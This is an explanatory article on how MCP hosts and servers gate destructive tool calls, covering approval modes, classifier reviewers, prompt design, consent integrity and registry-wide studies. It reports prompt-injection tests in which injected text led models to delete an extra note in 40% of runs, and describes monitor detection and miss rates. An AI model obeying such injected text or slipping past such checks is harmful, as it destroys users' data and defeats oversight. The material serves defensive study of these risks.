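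In Gemini CLI, the scope of a permission depends on the mode in which the user grants it. The modes run from `plan`, which allows only research, through `default` and `autoEdit` to `yolo`, which approves everything. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, "Allow for all future sessions" applies to the current mode and all more permissive ones. A permission granted in `default` mode therefore doesn't apply in `plan` mode, but one granted in `plan` mode applies in every mode.

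Long-lasting permissions are also risky because a server can change a tool after the user has approved it, and a permission tied to the tool's name still applies to the changed version. Permissions that end with the session limit the damage, but the user has to approve the tool again in the next session. Some hosts also let users or administrators prevent permanent approval of the most dangerous tools. In VS Code, setting a tool to false under `chat.tools.eligibleForAutoApproval` removes the "always allow" option from its prompt.

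### Approval by a classifier

A tool's annotations are the same for every call, but a classifier can use the call's arguments and the conversation. For example, it could allow the deletion of "old draft" because the user asked for it, but block a deletion of "tax records" that nobody requested.

Hosts differ in what happens when the classifier doesn't approve a call. In VS Code's "Assisted permissions", a language model judges each call, and the user has to confirm any that it doesn't approve. In Codex CLI's "auto-review", a model reviews actions in the user's place, but only those that already need approval, such as MCP calls with side effects. It checks them for data theft, attempts to obtain credentials, lasting damage to security and destruction. It rejects critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorization and no rule forbids them. If the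 reviewer crashes or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

OpenAI has also built a separate monitor into Codex CLI. Matin's *add(core): arc_monitor* describes how Codex sends the monitor a proposed MCP call with the relevant part of the conversation. The monitor's possible responses include referring the decision to the user and blocking the call.

In August 2026, Codex CLI added `--approve-for-me`, a single command-line option that switches to automatic review, as Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*. Users previously had to configure three separate settings, and if they missed one, they still got the ordinary prompts.

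Outsiders can't easily judge how well these classifiers work. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) reports second-hand that the Codex CLI reviewer catches 96.1% of malicious behaviour and reduces interruptions by a factor of about 200. If the first figure holds in practice, roughly one malicious action in 26 still gets through. That rate might be enough for an attacker who can try many times, particularly since a classifier that reads the conversation may also read the injected text. VS Code warns its users that the model "can make mistakes".

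A classifier also only partly satisfies MCP's recommendation to keep a human in the loop, because a model approves calls on the user's behalf. A host follows the recommendation more closely if it sends doubtful cases to the user instead of letting the classifier make the final decision.

### Runs without a user

A scheduled job may reach step 5 of the algorithm when nobody is available to answer a prompt. Unless the host can wait for an answer, it has to either refuse the call or run it without confirmation.

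When Yao and colleagues ran Codex CLI without an interactive user and asked it to delete a note on a test server, it blocked the call because nobody could approve it. Crush, another coding agent for the terminal, asks before MCP calls when a user is present but approves them automatically in non-interactive runs. A developer who tests a task in Crush at the keyboard and then schedules it to run overnight would therefore lose the confirmation prompt when nobody is there to supervise the calls.

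In the open-source agent ironclaw, background jobs can run only the tools on a list prepared in advance, and they ignore the approval requirements that would apply in a conversation. This works well for a narrow job. A nightly task that sorts notes could have `list_notes` and `add_note` on its list but not `delete_note`, and a prompt injection couldn't change the list. If a job has to delete things, the list doesn't stop it from deleting the wrong ones.

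VS Code's Autopilot, meant for users who don't want to supervise a task, approves all tool calls, answers questions that would otherwise hold up the work, and retries after errors. This is risky for a tool such as `pay_invoice`, because if a reply is lost, Autopilot may treat the lost reply as an error and repeat the payment without approval. However, Autopilot cancels questions that an MCP server sends to the user, and VS Code's guidance to server developers is not to continue with an action when that happens.

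Refusing is the safer choice for actions that can't be reversed, but it makes some jobs impossible. In the Google forum thread *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, a developer describes a tool they built that only logs interactions. Antigravity, Google's coding environment, asked for approval every time the agent used the tool and ignored an `alwaysAllow` entry that the developer had copied from other products. A permission for that one tool would have solved the problem without affecting other tools.

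### How many applications have an approval step

The products above are well known, and lesser-known applications may behave differently. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 host applications with public code on GitHub. They looked for three kinds of control in the code:

| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs at least part of its MCP activity | 90.8% |
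| Lets the user enable or disable tools or servers | 77.2% |
| Blocks a tool call until the user approves it | 37.2% |

The logging figure is less reassuring than it looks because it includes applications that log only the connection to a server, and because logging a call doesn't prevent it.

The most common combination, found in 40.0% of applications, was logging and an enable/disable control with no approval step. These applications follow steps 1 and 5 of the algorithm, with "run" as the default. Another 32.3% had all three controls. The 20.0% that had neither an approval step nor a way to disable tools let the model use any tool on any connected server. NextChat, for example, logs the request and passes it straight to the server. ChatMCP, by contrast, opens a dialog that the user can close only by allowing or cancelling the call.

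To find the applications, Majeed and colleagues ran 46 searches on GitHub and removed projects with fewer than 10 stars or less than 10 KB of content. This left 6,994 candidates, many of which were servers or documentation. They used GPT-5 to sort the candidates by type. On 68 projects they had classified by hand, GPT-5 identified 19 of the 21 host applications and labeled no other project as one.

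A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then looked for the controls in up to 20 files per application, which a keyword search had ranked as most relevant. It could answer "unsure", and the researchers resolved most of those cases by hand. Its answers matched the researchers' labels in 98.3% of cases for 50 applications, but the researchers had developed the categories from those same 50. A later check of 30 randomly chosen applications is better evidence, and it found an accuracy of 96.5% overall and at least 93.1% for each category. Even if the approval category had the lowest accuracy and every error went in the same direction, the true share would still be below half.

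The 37.2% may nevertheless understate how often ordinary users have an approval step available, because only 68.7% of the applications were assistants for end users. The rest were tools for developers or infrastructure, where a prompt often makes little sense. Majeed and colleagues don't give a separate figure for assistants, but it could be at most about 54%, which assumes that all 638 approval steps belonged to assistants.

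An approval step in the code isn't always active. Majeed and colleagues report that the desktop assistant 5ire asks before each call and lets the user choose always, never or once, but Yao and colleagues list it among the hosts with no approval step by default. The prompt may be off until the user changes a setting, or the code may have changed between the two studies. In either case, the 37.2% is the share of applications that can ask, and the share that do ask in a fresh installation is probably lower.

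### Fewer prompts or more annotations

The Model Context Protocol maintainers see a split between agent developers, who prefer sandboxes to confirmation prompts, and companies, which want more annotations. Both sides have understandable reasons. When VS Code's agent mode was new, a user wrote that clicking "Continue" had become "my full-time job". Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025) reports that Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, responded by recommending the setting that approves all tool calls automatically.

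A sandbox can make many confirmation prompts unnecessary for commands on the user's own machine. By default, Codex CLI lets the model's commands write only to the current workspace and denies them network access. It can work within these limits without asking, and OpenAI advises developers to commit their files often so they can undo unwanted changes.

This argument is weaker for MCP tools, because much of what they do happens outside the sandbox. OpenAI describes the sandbox as a limit on model-generated commands, and VS Code's sandbox restricts terminal commands but not every tool. Codex CLI's rules reflect this difference by letting it ask for approval of a tool call with side effects even when the call involves no command or local file.

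At a company, an administrator may have to set rules for hundreds of tools that other people wrote, and annotations let them write one rule for a whole class of tools. StackOne's *MCP tool annotations*, from a company that sells connectors to businesses, describes how to generate the labels automatically. A tool counts as read-only if all its declared effects are reading or searching, and as destructive if any of them is deletion. This is more consistent than labelling each tool by hand, but it can miss destructive tools. For example, a tool that runs arbitrary queries has the effect "execute", so the rule doesn't label it destructive even though a query may delete data.

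More annotations will help only if hosts use them. Of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues examined, only VS Code and Codex CLI had a default rule that removes the prompt when a tool is labelled read-only. Outreach tells its customers that most MCP clients automatically approve read-only tools. Many hosts do, but usually because they automatically approve all tools.

Vaughan describes a vicious circle in which developers don't annotate their tools because hosts ignore the labels, and hosts ignore the labels because so few tools have them. Codex CLI gives developers a reason to annotate by running tools marked as read-only in parallel, which makes them faster. This also gives developers a reason to mislabel tools, since a tool wrongly marked as read-only runs faster and avoids the confirmation prompt.

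## What the approval prompt shows and how people answer it

An approval prompt protects the user only if they can recognize a harmful call and refuse it. That depends on what the host displays and how closely the user is still reading prompts when the harmful call appears.

### What a user needs to know

If a host asks only "Allow `delete_note`?", the user can't give a sensible answer without knowing which note. Five kinds of information help, and the host gets them from different places:

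| Information | Example | Where the host can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and server | `delete_note` on the work server, not the private one | its own record of connections |
| Full arguments | the title "tax records" | the call it is about to send |
| Effect | the note and its attachments disappear | the server's description and hints, or a dry run |
| Reversibility | there is no trash folder | usually only the server |
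| Earlier steps | the model had just read a note written by a stranger | the conversation |

The approval prompt should show the tool's name and arguments, since the host already has both. It should also identify the server, because two servers can offer tools with the same name. The Model Context Protocol maintainers advise clients that combine tools from several servers to distinguish between tools, for example by adding a prefix to each name.

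The effect of a call and whether it can be undone are harder to show, because the hints describe the tool rather than the specific call and may be false. A careful host could attribute the hints to the server, as in "the server describes this tool as destructive".

A tool call that looks harmless by itself can be harmful because of the steps before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. After reading a vendor's note that contains a prompt injection, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

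### What hosts offer

Published comparisons of hosts cover the answers a user can give better than the text the prompt shows. According to *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code and Cursor have fairly detailed permissions for their built-in functions, but for the same functions supplied through MCP they offer only a choice such as "Allow Once" or "Always Allow" for the whole tool.

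Other products give the user more ways to respond. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that LangChain, a library for building agents, lets the user approve a call, reject it or edit its parameters before it runs. A user could, for example, correct the recipient of an email instead of refusing to send it. The coding agent Devin asks the user to approve a whole plan and later the finished code changes, and the user can attach comments to the plan.

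Li and colleagues built a program called ConLeash that sits between the host and its servers and offers narrower permissions. If the model tries to search a sales folder, the user can allow searches in that folder only, and a later search of the home directory triggers a new prompt. In a study with 16 participants, people granted these lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted permission for a whole tool in the comparison system, and 15 preferred ConLeash. In 50 real agent sessions, the program detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. The study shows that people like and use narrower options, which should reduce the number of prompts, but it doesn't show that they recognize harmful calls more often.

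In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that no MCP client showed annotations as context in its approval prompts. No later survey of hosts appears to have checked this, so it may be out of date. ChatGPT and Claude show labels in their lists of tools, but these don't help a user who is looking at an approval prompt for a single call.

### An experiment with four prompts

Hossain and colleagues tested how much an approval prompt's content matters. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the prompt, 20 to each. Every participant decided whether to approve each of 12 requests from an agent, six of which violated the user's instructions.

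| The prompt shows | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the call would send it to the auditor. This isn't labeled as a violation, so the user still has to compare the statement with the original instruction.

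Approved violations fell from 66 of 120 with the first version to 29 of 120 with the last, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. It is much less certain that stating the consequence works better than listing the same facts in a log. After statistical adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that stating the consequence reduces approved violations by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, each of these two versions failed in 7 of 30 cases.

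MCP already recommends showing a tool's inputs, and the experiment suggests this is worth the extra seven seconds. Still, participants who saw the exact arguments approved more than two in five violations. Stating the consequences of a call would help with some of these, but the host needs software that can work out what the consequences are. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and any violation it misses never appears in the prompt.

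The participants were unpaid, the researchers did not preregister their analysis, and half of the requests were violations. A person who sees a harmful call once a month has less reason to stay alert, so real users would probably approve a larger share of harmful calls.

Browser makers faced the same problem earlier. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt, which found that the design of a browser warning strongly affects how well it works. They also cite a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. This is a reason to make the prompt for a deletion look different from the prompt for a search.

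### The displayed call must be the executed call

A detailed prompt is useless if the host then runs something else. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the missing property consent integrity. It adapts a rule from digital signatures, where the document on the screen must match the document the person signs. Weng sets four conditions:

1. A trusted component produces the display from the real action, not from the agent's account of it.
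2. The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as network destinations and irreversible destruction.
3. The user sees the prompt and answers it through a channel that the agent can neither alter nor answer.
4. No other action can run under that approval.

The first condition matters because, according to Weng, current coding agents write the summary that the user approves. That summary can be mistaken if the agent has misunderstood its task, or deliberately misleading if an attacker controls the agent.

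Weng proposes a mediator, a program outside the agent that intercepts and analyses each action. If the mediator finds a danger or can't tell what the action does, it shows the user its own description of the action. It hashes the exact action the user approves, hashes the action again before execution, and blocks it if the two hashes differ.

An MCP tool call is a structured message, so the host can store the call, display its name and arguments, and send the stored copy once the user agrees. This makes it easier to ensure that the server receives the call the user approved. It is still hard for users to know what they are approving, because the message doesn't show what the server's code will do with it.

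Weng's prototype mediator for shell commands flagged 90.0% of a public collection of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary programs and let the other 10.0% pass without a prompt. All the commands that passed used programs on its list of trusted tools. It also prompted for 95.9% of 28,798 examples of normal use. Shortening the list would let fewer dangerous commands through but cause even more prompts. Weng implemented the analysis and the hash check but only assumed that the agent can't bypass the mediator or interfere with the prompt.

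An approval can also fail even when the call sent is identical to the one the user saw. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes "stale consent", in which the same call has a different effect because something changed after the user agreed. For example, a user approves an email to a mailing list, and someone adds an outside address to the list before the host sends the call. The hash still matches because the call itself has not changed. The paper proposes EffectGuard, a program that does a dry run of risky actions so that approval can apply to their effects.

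*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties an approval to the state of the data and to a single execution. If a user approves payment of invoice 4711 and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval is no longer valid. The approval also covers only one payment, even if it is presented twice, which would help prevent duplicate payments after a lost reply. This is difficult for an MCP host because the relevant state is on the server. The host could check it with a read-only call just before execution, but it would have to know which tool to call and what counts as a relevant change.

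### How often people approve

The largest published figures on approval come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, where most prompts are about shell commands and file changes rather than MCP tools. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic published both figures to explain a feature that replaces most prompts with a classifier, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly.

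A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If 97 of 100 calls are harmless and wanted, an attentive user will approve those 97. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with than a prompt for one command does, since they can reject it for being clumsy or incomplete.

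The number of people who turn prompts off is better evidence that people tire of them. In the same post, Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

Experienced users also rely more on auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as trust building gradually. Part of the rise could come from which users stay, since people who dislike supervising an agent closely may also use it most.

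### Whether people notice a harmful call

Anthropic tested whether people read approval prompts by showing a harmful one to 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

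This is far below the 45% of violations that participants in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues refused even with the least informative prompt. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. Hossain's participants only had to judge requests, half of which were bad. Anthropic's testers were trying to write code and encountered one bad command, which is closer to ordinary use.

The testing still differed from ordinary use. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because testers who click through prompts quickly also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

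### A hundred prompts or ten

Suppose a model makes 100 tool calls a day and one of them is harmful. One host asks the user to approve all 100, while another asks about ten and runs the rest without asking. In both cases the user is the only protection, and the harmful call is equally likely to come at any point in the day.

If the ten prompts always include the harmful call, the second host protects better as soon as attention per prompt falls at all between ten prompts and 100. But the rule that picks the ten may miss the harmful call, which then runs without a question. Asking less protects more if

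(chance the harmful call is among the ten) × (chance of refusal with 10 prompts) > (chance of refusal with 100 prompts).

The required fall in attention therefore depends on how well the host chooses:

| Chance the harmful call is among the ten | Attention must fall by more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10%, if the host picks at random | 90% |

Anthropic's figures can be used to roughly estimate the actual fall in attention. If a user refuses a harmful call 17% of the time during the first 50 prompts and 5% of the time after that, the average refusal rate is 17% over ten prompts and 11% over 100, a fall of about 35%. Showing ten prompts instead of 100 then protects the user more if the ten include the harmful call at least 65% of the time.

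If the only danger is an honest mistake, a host might reach that level by skipping the prompt for tools with reassuring labels. In the simulation by Yao and colleagues, this rule let through about one in 20 destructive tools, or at least one in ten by the fuller count. These figures are shares of tools, not of calls. So many tools lack labels that the number of prompts may not fall to ten. The rule gives no protection against a malicious server, because the server chooses its own labels.

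Showing users fewer approval prompts also leaves them time to read more informative ones. At the median times that Hossain and colleagues measured, answering 100 prompts a day with a short description would take about 27 minutes, while answering ten that state the consequence of the call would take under six.

Neither host protects the user well in this example, though. The user approves the harmful call on 89 days out of 100 with the host that always asks, and on 83 with the host that shows ten prompts, even if those ten always include the harmful call.

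### A power that people rarely use

One can answer that the ability to refuse a tool call is worth having even if people rarely use it, because refusing one deletion may justify many unnecessary clicks.

The arithmetic supports this for calls that could do a lot of damage. In the earlier example, a harmful call cost €500 and reading a prompt cost 5 cents. If users refuse 13.6% of harmful calls, as Anthropic's testers did, a prompt is worthwhile when more than about one call in 1,360 is harmful. If they refuse only 5%, the rate late in a session, the threshold rises to one in 500. For a call that could destroy €50,000 worth of work, the threshold at that 5% rate is one in 50,000.

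The comparison with a smoke alarm is less convincing, because the power to refuse loses value if the host wears out the user's patience with prompts for harmless calls, whereas an alarm doesn't become harder to hear by staying silent. Human testers also added little as a second check in Anthropic's study, refusing only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when an agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

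Users can also interrupt the agent while it works, without waiting for a prompt. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" rather than approving every action. New users interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, so experienced users seem to keep watching even though they approve fewer actions.

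Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is clearly about preventing damage. Interrupting also works only if the user acts in time. A user can stop an hour of misguided editing partway through, but `send_email` finishes before anyone can react, so the user has to be able to refuse such a call beforehand.

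Irreversible calls may be few enough for a person to read each prompt properly. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A host that asked only before those would show eight prompts for every 1,000 calls. The figure relies on Claude's own classification of the calls, and almost half came from software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to undo. An assistant that mostly sends messages and pays bills would have to ask much more often.

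## Confirmation by the server, and what happens when both sides are combined

A server can ask for confirmation before it acts, so a user may still get the chance to refuse a deletion even if the host never shows an approval prompt. But the server can usually reach the user only through the host, and it can't detect whether the host has already asked.

### Elicitation, approval pages and flags

MCP's own method is elicitation, in which the host shows the server's question to the user and the client sends back one of three answers. According to the Model Context Protocol page on elicitation, `accept` means the user explicitly approved, `decline` means the user refused, and `cancel` means the user closed the dialog without choosing. Only `accept` should lead to a deletion. Clients don't have to support elicitation, but those that do MUST make clear which server sent the question and MUST offer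 clear ways to decline and cancel. These rules are stricter than those for the host's own approval prompt, which use SHOULD.

A server can also send the user to an approval page on the web, where the user logs in, sees the pending deletion and confirms it. The server can send the link outside MCP, for instance by email, or through the host using URL mode elicitation. In URL mode, `accept` means only that the user agreed to open the link, so the server has to check its own records to find out whether the user confirmed the deletion. It must also verify who opened the page. Otherwise an employee could forward the link to a manager, who might approve the employee's payment while believing it was their own.

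A simpler method is an extra argument, often named `confirm`. The server deletes a note only if the call contains `confirm: true`. But the model fills in the arguments, so it can set this one too without involving a person. A `dry_run` argument has the same problem, because the model can switch it off. So does a preview that comes with a token, because the model can send the token back in a second call.

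In tests by Yao and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user. The model did nothing wrong, because the user had asked for that deletion, but setting the flag added no confirmation from the user. A flag may still slow down a careless model, and a preview is useful to show when the host does prompt the user.

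### Fail-open and fail-closed tools

A server that relies on elicitation must handle clients that don't support it and requests that fail. A fail-open tool runs anyway, so it works on every host, but it runs without any confirmation if the host doesn't ask for one either. A fail-closed tool refuses to run without an answer, which makes it useless on many hosts.

Yao and colleagues are nearly right that the specification doesn't tell servers whether to run a tool when the client lacks elicitation. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to return an error if processing a request needs a capability that the client has not declared. So if a developer considers confirmation necessary for `delete_note`, the server must return an error instead of deleting the note when the client lacks elicitation. But the developer decides whether confirmation is necessary, and can let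 the tool run without it if they consider it optional.

Developers have made different choices, sometimes within one server. Harness' *Approvals and safety* describes the MCP server of Harness, a company that sells software delivery tools. On clients without elicitation, the server's tools for creating, updating and executing run without confirmation, but `harness_delete` does not run. Blocking deletions protects against the most obvious danger, although an unconfirmed update can still overwrite a working configuration. Harness lists Claude Desktop and Windsurf among the clients that do not yet support elicitation. Whoever runs the server can also set a risk level up to which operations need no confirmation, and the highest setting includes deletions.

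Kubernetes MCP Server's *Configuration Reference* explains that operators can write their own confirmation rules for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. For example, a rule can require confirmation before any deletion in the part of the system named `kube-system`. Such a rule applies to individual operations, so it can be much more precise than a label on a whole tool. However, if the client can't relay the question to the user, the server by default proceeds anyway and only logs a warning. Operators can prevent this by changing the fallback from "allow" to "deny".

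The server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default. Yao and colleagues quote its developer's reason: "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Some clients do, but the developer can't know which client a user will connect.

Official guidance can leave the choice open too. AWS's *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway* recommends a fallback "such as using default values or skipping the operation". For a deletion, the two may have opposite results. Skipping the operation is fail-closed, but if the default value is "yes", the file is deleted.

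### How registry servers confirm destructive calls

To find out how common each arrangement is, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry. They took the 200 with the most stars on GitHub and drew 800 at random from the 17,354 others that met their criteria. They read the code without running it. A program picked out 1,895 tools that might be destructive, and language models classified a sample of 366, of which 269 were. The researchers sorted these into five tiers by what the server does under its default settings:

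| Tier | What the server does | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | sends no destructive label and asks for no confirmation | 70% |
| T1 | sends a destructive label but asks for no confirmation | 20% |
| T2 | accepts a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| T3 | asks through elicitation, but runs if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| T4 | refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

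The shares are estimates for all 17,354 eligible repositories, so each of the 800 drawn at random counts for about 22. They are also corrected for tools that the program missed. In 40 repositories that the researchers checked in full, the program missed 83% of the destructive tools.

T0 and T1 together make up an estimated 90% of destructive tools, with a 95% interval from 82% to 95%. This total is more reliable than the split between the two tiers. The missed tools came from 17 of the 40 repositories, and leaving out any one of these keeps the total between 87% and 91%. The label in T1 makes little difference in practice, because 39 of the 41 hosts studied handled calls the same way by default with or without a destructive hint.

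Popular servers are not clearly safer. Among the destructive tools the program flagged, 43% of those in the 200 most-starred repositories were in T0, compared with 34% of those in the other repositories.

The language models were good at recognizing the tiers. Two people independently classified 60 tools and agreed with the models on 58. For a second test, the researchers altered the confirmation code or labels of 20 tools, left four others unchanged and wrote 30 small servers. The models classified all of them correctly. However, the models had counted some harmless or reversible actions as destructive, and correcting for this would remove about 12% of the tools.

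Elicitation turned out to be rare. Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention it, and 19 contain tools that use it by default before a destructive action. There are 168 such tools. If the host can't relay the question, they behave as follows:

- 100 accept a flag that the model can set.
- 30 run without any confirmation.
- 38 refuse.

So 130 of the 168 can run without a person's answer, even though their developers wrote a question. The program flagged only about a quarter of the tools that elicit, so the shares for T3 and T4 are probably somewhat too low. A complete count would probably not change the overall result much, because so few repositories use elicitation.

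### A dropped database

The same study covers 41 open-source hosts: 25 applications and 16 agent SDKs. Seven show an approval prompt before ordinary MCP calls, Codex CLI decides based on annotations, Qwen Code uses a classifier, and 32 have no approval step by default. Only six of those 32 show a server's questions to the user without extra configuration. On the other 26, a fail-open tool runs by default without giving anyone a chance to refuse.

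Yao and colleagues found a database server in the registry whose tool for dropping a database, which means deleting it completely, is fail-open. Suppose a user connects this server to Cline and asks the model to clean up some old test data. The call could then proceed as follows:

1. The model misreads the task and requests the tool with the name of the production database.
2. Cline has no approval step by default, so its client sends the call at once. It doesn't declare support for elicitation.
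3. The server's code finds that the client can't relay a question, and skips it.
4. The server drops the database and reports success.

The server's developer wrote a confirmation step, but it never ran. LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel would produce the same result by default. VS Code prompts the user and also relays elicitation, so the user would normally get two questions about the same call.

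The researchers mostly used AI coding agents to trace how each host handles a call. A second agent, from a different vendor, independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same conclusion on all of them. The researchers also ran seven hosts against their own test server and asked each to delete a note titled "old draft". The coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted it without a prompt when the server only labelled the tool as destructive. When the server required elicitation and failed closed, four of these five hosts couldn't relay the question to the user, so the note wasn't deleted. The fifth, the SDK fast-agent, showed the user a form.

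These runs matched the source code except in opencode, where the code that the researchers read supports elicitation but the release they ran did not. A user's installed version may therefore behave differently from the version in the study.

### Unwanted deletions in the test runs

Yao and colleagues also tested what happens when a model without human supervision reads a prompt injection. The user asked for a list of notes and the deletion of one. The list came back with text that told the model to delete a second note as well. The researchers ran this task 1,200 times, with five low-cost models on the four SDKs, none of which asks for approval by default. The model deleted the second note in 479 runs, or 40%:

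| Model | Unwanted deletions in 240 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 |

Without an approval step, the outcome depended on the model, and the choice of SDK made little difference. Excluding DeepSeek's runs, each SDK carried out between 105 and 126 unwanted deletions in 240 runs.

A third of the runs used a server that only labelled the tool as destructive, and all 180 attempted deletions in those runs succeeded. The other runs used a server that required a confirmation flag. When the injected text didn't mention the flag, the server stopped 42 of 169 attempts because the model failed to set the flag. When the text mentioned the flag, the server stopped only three of 175. An attacker can often learn a flag's name from a server's public code, so the last result is the better guide to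 a deliberate attack.

Deletion rates ranged from zero to about 90% across the five models, so the overall rate of 40% mostly reflects the choice of models. All five were cheap, and stronger models may follow such instructions less often. But the finding that a label never stopped an attempt doesn't depend on the model's strength, because the server runs any valid call it receives.

### Pairing tools with hosts

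Whether a person gets to decide depends on both the tool and the host, so Yao and colleagues worked out what would happen for each pairing of a destructive tool with a host. If the host prompts for the tool, the pair counts as approved by a person. Otherwise, the server's behaviour decides. An approval page outside MCP works on any host, and elicitation works only if the host relays questions. If it doesn't, fail-closed tools refuse and all others run. Under default settings, the pairs divide as follows:

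| Outcome | 25 applications | All 41 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The host asks the user | 31.9% | 19.5% |
| The server asks through elicitation | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| The server asks outside MCP | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| The server refuses | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| A classifier decides | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| The tool runs without approval | 60.7% | 74.9% |

Including the destructive tools that the program had missed would raise the last figure for all hosts to 77.3%.

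The 60.7% is close to the share of applications without an approval step (16 of 25, or 64%) because servers rarely make up for a missing prompt. With those applications, servers ask the user in only 3.3% of pairs. The result therefore depends heavily on which applications are on the list.

Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, reduced the unapproved share from 60.7% to 47.5%. If none of the seven ever ran a destructive tool without approval, the expected share would be 60.7% × 25/32, or 47.4%. So, at least according to their documentation, these products almost always ask for approval by default.

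These figures weight every application equally, regardless of how many users it has. If most people use applications that ask for approval, the share of actual tool calls that run without approval could be far below 47.5%. It could also be higher, because the study only covers default settings and users can turn off a host's approval prompts. Even when a host shows a prompt, the user may approve the call without reading it.

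### Three possible changes

Yao and colleagues calculated how the results would change if all hosts or all servers behaved differently. The table gives their figures for the 25 applications. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the user would be asked about a tool that their program had flagged as possibly destructive but that the language models judged harmless. The refusals include cases in which the host has already prompted the user, so the first figure is slightly higher than in the previous table.

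| Change | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses | User gets a question about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool has a reassuring label | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying elicitation everywhere would have little effect, because so few tools use it. But it would not take much work, and it would make adding a confirmation step more worthwhile for server developers.

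The second change, prompting for every tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive, follows from MCP's defaults. It would remove most of the unapproved pairs, although the remaining share would be higher if the missed tools were included. It would also trigger prompts for most harmless tools, because they usually have no label to exempt them. Server developers could reduce these prompts by labelling their harmless tools. If people pay less attention as prompts multiply, the gain in safety would be smaller than the table shows.

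If every destructive tool failed closed through elicitation, none would run without approval, but 71.0% would not run at all. That is close to the share of applications that don't relay elicitation (18 out of 25). In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the user would approve the call in the host's prompt and the server would still refuse it, because the server has no way to detect that approval.

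Combining the first and third changes would avoid the refusals. If every host relayed elicitation and every destructive tool required an answer, a person would decide in every pair. But thousands of server developers would have to rewrite their tools, and users of hosts that already prompt would have to approve each destructive call twice. Changing the hosts' defaults requires far fewer people to act. Yao and colleagues recommend that application developers add an approval step, which most SDKs make possible.

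### Whether a server could believe a host

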